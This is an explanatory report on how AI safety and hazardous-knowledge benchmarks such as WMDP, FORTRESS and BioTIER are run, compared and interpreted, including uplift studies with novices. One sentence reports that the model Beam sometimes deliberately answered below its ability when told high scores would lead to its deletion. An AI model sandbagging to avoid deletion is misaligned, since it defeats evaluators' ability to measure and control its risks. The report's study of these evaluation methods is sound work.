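Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. Replies can still vary, for instance because of how a company groups requests on its computers, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance also recommends keeping every prompt and reply, the judge's output and the exact version of the test code, as well as starting with small trial runs and comparing the results with others' published scores. A large gap may mean that the host is running a faulty copy of the model, or one compressed to save memory.

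Different versions of a test can share the same name. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page gives results for 81 models that received each harmful request directly, and one program graded the replies. The original HarmBench used 16 attack methods and a different grader. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page reports results without a system message, unlike the original evaluation.

FORTRESS also has several versions: the original public prompts, the larger set behind Scale AI's leaderboard, and the Artificial Analysis adaptation. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

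### Equal settings or best settings

One prompt may suit some models better than others, so giving every model identical settings may not be fair. A model that misunderstands the instructions will score badly even if it knows the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore treats scoring separately from how models produce replies. Evaluators should always score every model in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompt and settings depends on their purpose. To measure the most a model can do, they may have to adjust the prompt for each model.

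Adjusting prompts can inflate scores, because the best result from 20 prompts is partly luck. The guidance recommends tuning on one part of the test set, typically 70% to 80%, and reporting results only on the rest. For WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, this would leave between 82 and 122 for the final score, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 percentage points. The 70% to 80% share is only a rule of thumb, and a standard prompt or a separate source of tuning questions may work better for a small test set.

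The guidance leaves out refusal testing, where the best settings are harder to define. Marshall and colleagues ran models at their highest reasoning settings, although many users will have lower ones. Weidener and colleagues used a short, neutral system message because, in pilot runs, the models' responses to harmless prompts varied more without one. This makes refusals easier to compare across levels of risk, but it may also have removed some real differences between the models as users encounter them.

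### How much a system message can change

In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the company Writer built by further training the open-weight model GLM-5.2. They ran the public part of FORTRESS with a single judge. Their safety score is 100 minus the risk score, so higher is safer.

| System tested | Safety score | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
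| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 97.2% |
| Palmyra x6 without the system message | 55.4 | 97.4% |
| Palmyra x6 with the system message | 67.0 | 96.4% |

The system message raised Palmyra x6's safety score by 11.6 points, to 67.0, and led it to refuse about five more of the 500 harmless prompts. Du and colleagues report a gain of only 8.6 points, but they compare the 67.0 with GLM-5.2's score of 58.4, which changes both the model and the message. Without the message, Palmyra x6 scored 3 points below GLM-5.2, a gap small enough to be chance.

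Writer's service adds the message automatically, so 67.0 is the right figure for its customers. Ranking that score against GLM-5.2's 58.4 would be misleading, because GLM-5.2 might have improved just as much with the same message.

Some models are much more sensitive to the system message than others. Weidener and colleagues tried four system messages on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The order of the companies stayed the same. But the last three models had refused almost nothing in the main test, which used only one system message, so a reader who saw only those results would think they hardly ever refuse biology requests.

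### A model and the service around it

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A deployed service also includes the system message, any filters that check requests or replies, and the computers that run them. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private, so the public can use only the service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

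For its Safety Index, which covers 56 models, Artificial Analysis accesses proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without added filters. It does this to simulate how a motivated person could use each one.

For that purpose, the difference in treatment is reasonable. Someone seeking harmful help can run an open-weight model without filters but can't remove them from a proprietary service. The results can therefore show which option makes harmful help harder to get. They may still make open-weight models look safer than they are, because users can also alter the weights.

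If only some models run behind a filter, we can't tell from their refusal rates which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. Suppose two identical models each refuse 60% of harmful requests. One is available only through a service whose filter blocks half of the requests the model would have answered, so the service refuses 80%. The other runs without a filter, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the filter.

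The index also doesn't show how an open-weight model behaves when a company offers it with the company's own filters. A hospital choosing between two such services would need to test both with their filters on. Comparisons among the open-weight models in the index are easier to interpret because none of them has a filter.

It is hard to tell from the replies alone whether a model or a filter refused. Weidener and colleagues found that 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's four models were labelled "safety policy". They take this as a sign of a filter with a few stock replies, and attribute the refusals to the whole route by which users reach the models. The label is fairly weak evidence, though, because a model that considered each request carefully could also refuse on grounds of safety policy every time. An explicit notice from the service that it blocked a request is better evidence.

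Developers can separate the effects of filters and refusal training by giving testers different kinds of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds that OpenAI reported giving outside testers: the normal service, the service with its filters off, and a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the filters, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the refusal training.

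Developers often publish results from only one of these conditions. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. These models are old, but a ranking that copied each developer's figures would still compare a model with few safeguards to one with all of them.

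### Scores that change after release

A company can change its service without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues tested four models on BioTIER a second time, weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. These are the shares of hazardous prompts that each refused:

| Model | May 2026 | July 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
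| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from last to second. In May none of its refusals came from a filter, and in July almost all of them did, so Google probably added a filter or made one stricter.

Testing models on different dates can also hide a difference between them. Grok 4.20 led GPT-5.5 by 13 points in May and by about 16 in July. A ranking that used Grok's July score and GPT-5.5's May score would show them almost level, at 68.0% and 67.2%.

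The judges were also commercial models and could have changed between the two runs. That is an unlikely explanation, because the share of harmless prompts each model answered moved by only about 2 points.

SecureBio now reruns BioTIER regularly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5, or about 28 more of the 144 prompts. Its refusal rate on hazardous prompts hardly changed. Over roughly a month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it answered slightly more of the harmless ones.

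SecureBio traced both changes to the number of requests the services blocked. Anthropic also said it had continued to reduce false alarms in its filters. The rise for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore good evidence that the service changed, but no evidence that the model itself learned to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology.

A builder can limit the problem by testing all the models within a few days and printing the date next to each score. Even then, the ranking of services may be out of date within weeks. The weights of a downloaded open-weight model stay the same, so if its score changes between two runs on the same questions, the cause must be in the test, such as a different setting, chance variation or a change in the judge.

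### How the weighting changes the order

A single overall score depends on how much each field counts, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B, two open models that Li and colleagues tested on WMDP in 2024, are an example. Both are long out of date, so they serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Average if fields count equally | Average if questions count equally |
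|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 60.3% |

The first average adds the three field scores and divides by three. For Yi-34B, that is (75.3 + 49.7 + 58.6) / 3 = 61.2. The second multiplies each field score by its number of questions, adds the results and divides by the total:

(75.3 × 1,273 + 49.7 × 1,987 + 58.6 × 408) / 3,668 = 59.6

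Yi-34B leads by 3.4 points in chemistry, and Mixtral leads by 2.3 in cybersecurity. Yi-34B has the higher overall score when fields count equally, since each of these two then makes up a third of the score. Mixtral has the higher overall score when questions count equally, because cybersecurity has far more questions than chemistry.

Counting fields equally gives one chemistry question almost as much weight as five cybersecurity questions. It also increases the margin of error, because the smallest field has the least precise score. The margin on the difference between these two models is about 1.6 points when questions count equally and 1.9 when fields do. The gaps between the models, 0.7 and 0.5 points respectively, are well within those margins, so the models are best described as tied.

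A model that clearly leads in every field would rank first overall under any choice of weights. When two models lead in different fields, the builder has to justify the weights with something outside the test, such as a judgement about which field is more dangerous, or leave out the overall score.

### Differences that arise by chance

Comparing every pair of 30 models takes 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, two equally good models will appear different 5% of the time by chance. If all 30 models were equally good, about 22 of the 435 pairs would therefore appear different. With 56 models, the number in the Artificial Analysis index, about 77 of 1,540 pairs would.

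These false differences tend to come in groups, because a model that happens to do badly on the chosen questions will look worse than many others at once. This makes the pattern seem more convincing than it is.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 435 pairs, the new level is about 0.01%, and the margin of error nearly doubles. Two models that score around 50% on 1,000 questions would need a gap of about 6.1 points, instead of 3.1, to count as different. The correction keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but it will miss many real ones.

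Weidener and colleagues used this correction to compare three versions of Claude Opus. With three pairs, the significance threshold for each was 1.67%. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were almost indistinguishable. Based on the majority of five replies to each prompt, version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about once in four million times, so the difference would remain significant even after the correction for 435 pairs.

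The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and controls the share of false differences among those reported, usually at 5%. For each pair of models, the researcher calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The researcher then sorts the pairs from smallest to largest p-value. With 435 pairs, the p-value in position k must be at most 0.05 × k / 435. The researcher finds the last pair that meets its limit and reports that pair and all those before it. Du and colleagues used this method in a separate study of political bias.

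The less strict method often makes sense for ranking models by hazardous knowledge, because a reader can tolerate a few false differences among a hundred. A decision about one model needs stronger evidence for the comparison it relies on.

### Presenting the results

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report uncertainty with their results, for example as standard errors or confidence intervals. NIST's 2026 publication AI 800-3 goes further and recommends generalised linear mixed models, statistical models that can estimate question difficulty and language models' ability together. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three general benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

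MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three sources of uncertainty in its AILuminate test: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the judge models, and variation in replies to the same prompt. A builder should state which of these an uncertainty interval covers and report the judge's measured error rate beside it.

A rank range shows how secure each model's place in the ranking is, so readers don't have to work it out from the intervals around the scores. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

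WMDP reports chemistry scores for four models, which gives six pairs to compare. A Bonferroni correction for six comparisons raises the margin of error on the difference between two scores from about 4.7 points to about 6.4.

| Model | Chemistry score | Rank by score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.7% | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Yi-34B | 58.6% | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.2% | 3 | 2 to 3 |
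| Zephyr-7B | 45.8% | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4's 6.1-point lead over Yi-34B would be statistically significant if this were the only comparison, but it falls just short after correcting for all six comparisons, and only Zephyr-7B's rank is certain.

Broad grades are another way to avoid false precision, and MLCommons uses them for AILuminate. They are easier to read than rank ranges, but two models with almost the same score can get different grades if a boundary falls between them. Publishing the score and its interval next to the grade lets readers notice these cases.

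Reporting results by field lets readers decide how much each field should count and see weaknesses that an average would hide. Gray Swan's tracker lists chemical and biological misuse separately, and each of its 78 model reports gives a date and says whether the model's weights are open or closed. For Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the model's safeguards for chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse.

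Comparing models separately in each field brings back the problem of chance differences. Comparing every pair of 30 models in three fields takes 1,305 comparisons, and about 65 of them would show a difference even if all the models were equal. The correction therefore has to cover every field in which the builder compares models.

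## Judging what a score says about real risk

Li and colleagues consider a low WMDP score reassuring, but they don't take a high one as proof that a model could help an attacker. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what yeast does probably can't bake bread unaided, but plenty of people who do know have never baked a loaf. Ho and Berg (2025) make the same distinction for biological-risk tests in general in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review published by the research group Epoch AI.

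The argument is most useful when some models score low, and hardly any still do.

### Current scores and saturation

Shanghai AI Lab gave WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to 18 models in July 2025. Amazon staff also report scores in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The newest chemistry scores, from November 2026, are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model.

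| Model or people tested | Reported by | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts in each field | Shanghai AI Lab | 60.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 (2024, for history) | Li and colleagues | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shanghai AI Lab | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| o4-mini | Shanghai AI Lab | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shanghai AI Lab | 85.2% | 79.4% |
| Nova Premier | Krishna and colleagues | 84% | 66% |
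| Nova 2.0 Lite | Krishna and colleagues | About 82% | 71% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | Not given | 62.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reflection AI | Not given | 78.2% |

Shanghai AI Lab describes both fields as saturated because every model beat the human experts. Beating the experts is a low bar because they worked without outside resources, while an attacker would have the internet, and because a specialist in one branch of biology may know little about another.

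Biology is close to saturation in the stricter sense, meaning that a test no longer separates the best models. In the Shanghai results, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 score within 1.4 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.8. The best score is only 5.5 points above GPT-4's score from 2024.

Chemistry questions still distinguish between models, with scores from 58.6% to 78.2% in Reflection AI's tests. But the best score in November 2026 was no higher than the best in July 2025, which is odd after 16 months of rapid progress. Faulty questions may set a ceiling near 80%. The marking probably matters too, since Reflection AI took the most probable answer letter without letting the models reason first. In the Shanghai tests, reasoning raised chemistry scores by 3 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 7 for two Qwen3 models.

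For cybersecurity, Amazon used knowledge tests and hacking challenges other than WMDP. GPT-4's 2024 score of 55.3% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions is too old to show whether those questions still distinguish between current models.

### Whether a low score is reassuring

Few ordinary models now score low enough to be reassuring. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, beat the human experts by about 10 points in both fields. In chemistry, Beam scored 19 points above the experts and about the same as GPT-4 did in 2024, so the knowledge that Reflection AI describes as "limited" is limited only in comparison with other recent models.

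A low score can also be misleading. Refusals, or training that only suppresses the answers, can lower the score without removing the knowledge. A model may deliberately answer below its ability, as Beam sometimes did when Reflection AI told it that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. And WMDP tests recall, so a model that scores poorly might still find the answers by searching the web.

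A low score is most convincing for a model whose developer kept the hazardous material out of its training data, especially if the score stays low when the questions change form.

### How developers use the scores

None of these developers judges a model's risk by its WMDP score alone. Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon, beyond what public tools already allow. A multiple-choice test can't measure that, so Amazon uses WMDP scores alongside studies by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights.

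To test Nova Premier, Nemesys Insights selected 120 biology prompts, leaving out any that appeared word for word in WMDP. The model answered 78 of the 120 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. The firm concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold. Li and colleagues interpret a high score similarly.

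For Nova 2.0 Lite, the firm ran a much larger study with nearly 800 participants. It judged the model below the overall threshold but found that the model meaningfully improved plans in the radiological field. Amazon responded with more filtering and monitoring. WMDP has no radiological section, so Amazon could not have used its scores to detect a problem in the one field where the study found one.

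Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe what is probably the same study, since it also involved Amazon and Nemesys Insights and had the same overall result. The participants had some scientific education but no expertise, and the study divided them into three groups:

- One group planned with only public tools, then revised its plans with the model's help.
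- One group planned with only public tools and did no revision.
- One group used the model from the start.

Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of the four fields. Expert-sounding help may add little if people can find most of it elsewhere.

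Shanghai AI Lab argues from its question scores that models' wide lead over experts effectively lowers barriers for attackers, although it didn't test whether anyone could do more with a model's help. Its overall judgement is more cautious. The lab says it can't rule out that most models need stronger safeguards for biological and chemical risks, and that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling.

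One of the lab's safety scores also mistakenly averages knowledge and refusals. It combines the error rates on two knowledge tests, one of them WMDP's biology questions, with the refusal rates on two safeguard tests. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 64 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 53, even though Claude refused more on average across the two safeguard tests. Llama scores higher because it got more of the knowledge questions wrong on average. *SciTrust 2.0* similarly counts a lower WMDP score as safer, which rewards ignorance of any kind.

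Reflection AI states the limits of its chemistry test more clearly. The questions don't show whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a task with several steps, so the company reads the scores together with other evidence. It rates Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", mainly because the model's knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models. This standard measures only what one release adds, so if each new model is slightly more capable than the last, every one could pass while the field becomes more dangerous.

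Beam's biology results illustrate the difference between having knowledge and being able to use it. Among 13 models, Beam came first on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and tied for third on another, but it came eleventh on two tasks that required many steps and software tools. Each task had only ten cases, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but Beam did much worse on them than its knowledge scores alone would have led us to expect.

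Amazon found a similar gap in cybersecurity. Nova Premier knew more than its predecessor, but it solved no more of the practical hacking challenges.

### The case against question tests, and the replies

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found WMDP less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of questions about practical laboratory problems, because many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions. This may be because the test came out of unlearning research.

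Ho and Berg's wider criticism is that question tests leave out two possible obstacles for an attacker. An attacker may lack hands-on skill, which people learn by practising and can't easily put into words, or access to laboratories and equipment. Developers also run other kinds of tests, but Ho and Berg found that developers publish too little about the methods for outsiders to interpret the results. Developers also have an incentive to test lightly, since a worrying result means extra work and restrictions.

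Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also examines the gap between what these tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner works at the University of Virginia and has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. Turner tried to use AI models while checking the facts in the review and ran into refusals from nearly all of them, which shows that users cannot always get the knowledge a model has.

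These criticisms have reasonable replies. Shanghai AI Lab accepts that studies with people would be the most direct measure, and uses question tests to decide when such studies are worthwhile. Ho and Berg themselves doubt that hands-on skill is the biggest obstacle, and note that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests give no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that nobody can rule it out, so they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

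This reply seems right about precaution, but it doesn't make the scores a good measure of risk. A test that almost every model passes can justify caution about all of them without helping a developer identify which ones need it most.

Harder questions help with saturation. *LABBench2* (2026), a test of biology research skills, uses more realistic tasks and open answers, and models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on its predecessor. VCT also leaves models more room to improve, since the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison scored 56.4% on its text-only questions. But human experts scored 21.1%, so models have already passed the expert score on this test too. Harder questions still don't test hands-on skill.

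### What happens when people use the models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people perform better with models than with the internet alone. Their results differ sharply, probably in part because the studies used different kinds of tasks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer-based problems from eight biology test sets. Some novices used several leading models and others used only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had used the internet on three of the four sets with expert results, but the experts may have been held back by having only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

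The models often scored even higher on their own than the novices did with their help. The novices evidently did not elicit the models' best answers, so a model's own score can overstate what a novice will achieve with it. Most participants (89.6%) still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This study measured success with benchmark questions, where a novice can copy a good answer, but laboratory work requires more than that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, the kind of evidence that Ho and Berg had said was probably necessary.

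The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random had access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without instruction in the techniques, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

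The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core sequence could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.76). The difference on the single task was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

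Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because the trial was too small. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence. Actual completion rates were low, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

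Still, the top of the laboratory estimate's range, 2.62, is just below the bottom of the question-based range, 2.63. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain much of the contrast between the results. The studies had different participants and measures, so this isn't a formal comparison, but it fits the view that question scores overstate how much models help novices in practice.

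Some details of the trial suggest why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text. The models often gave wrong technical details that a novice couldn't recognise as errors. More use of the models didn't predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

The trial doesn't show that current models are safe. It used models from mid-2025. Newer models might help more, and people have since become more practised at using them. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied.

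Reflection AI's own trial is much weaker evidence. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to write a plan in five hours, and none did any laboratory work. An expert gave the Beam group an average of 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's 56 points made up 85% of that group's total.

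Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't support this because nobody worked without a model. It shows only that most of these 20 people failed, whichever model they had. Even a few successes might matter if people with only the internet had all scored zero, but both models would look useless or worse if those people had scored 10 on average.

### Whether the scores mostly repeat general ability

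A test of hazardous knowledge may add little if a model's general ability already predicts its score. Shanghai AI Lab published WMDP scores alongside results on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, for 21 versions of its 18 models, some with reasoning switched on and off. The correlation with MMLU-Pro, calculated from those scores, is 0.86 for WMDP biology and 0.85 for WMDP chemistry. The biology and chemistry scores correlate with each other at 0.86, about as strongly as each does with MMLU-Pro.

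Squaring these figures suggests that general knowledge accounts for almost three quarters of the variation in WMDP scores, but three weak models strongly influence this result. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.62 for biology and 0.71 for chemistry, which correspond to about 40% and 50% of the variation among the stronger models. Some of the correlation also comes from shared subject matter, because MMLU-Pro includes biology and chemistry questions.

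A high correlation between WMDP scores and general capability scores means that a rise in WMDP scores from one generation of models to the next may reflect only general progress, and that ranking models by hazardous knowledge may largely repeat their ranking by general capability. The correlation doesn't make the scores wrong, because a model that knows more about science in general probably does know more that could be misused.

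A score is more informative when it departs from what the model's general ability predicts. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.7% in chemistry, about 9 points below what its MMLU-Pro result predicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off scored almost exactly as predicted. Claude 4 Sonnet may have known less about hazardous chemistry, or it may have refused some questions. The published accuracy doesn't show which, but a gap that large is a good reason to read the individual replies. The same comparison can help check whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, because removal should leave its WMDP score well below the level its general ability predicts.
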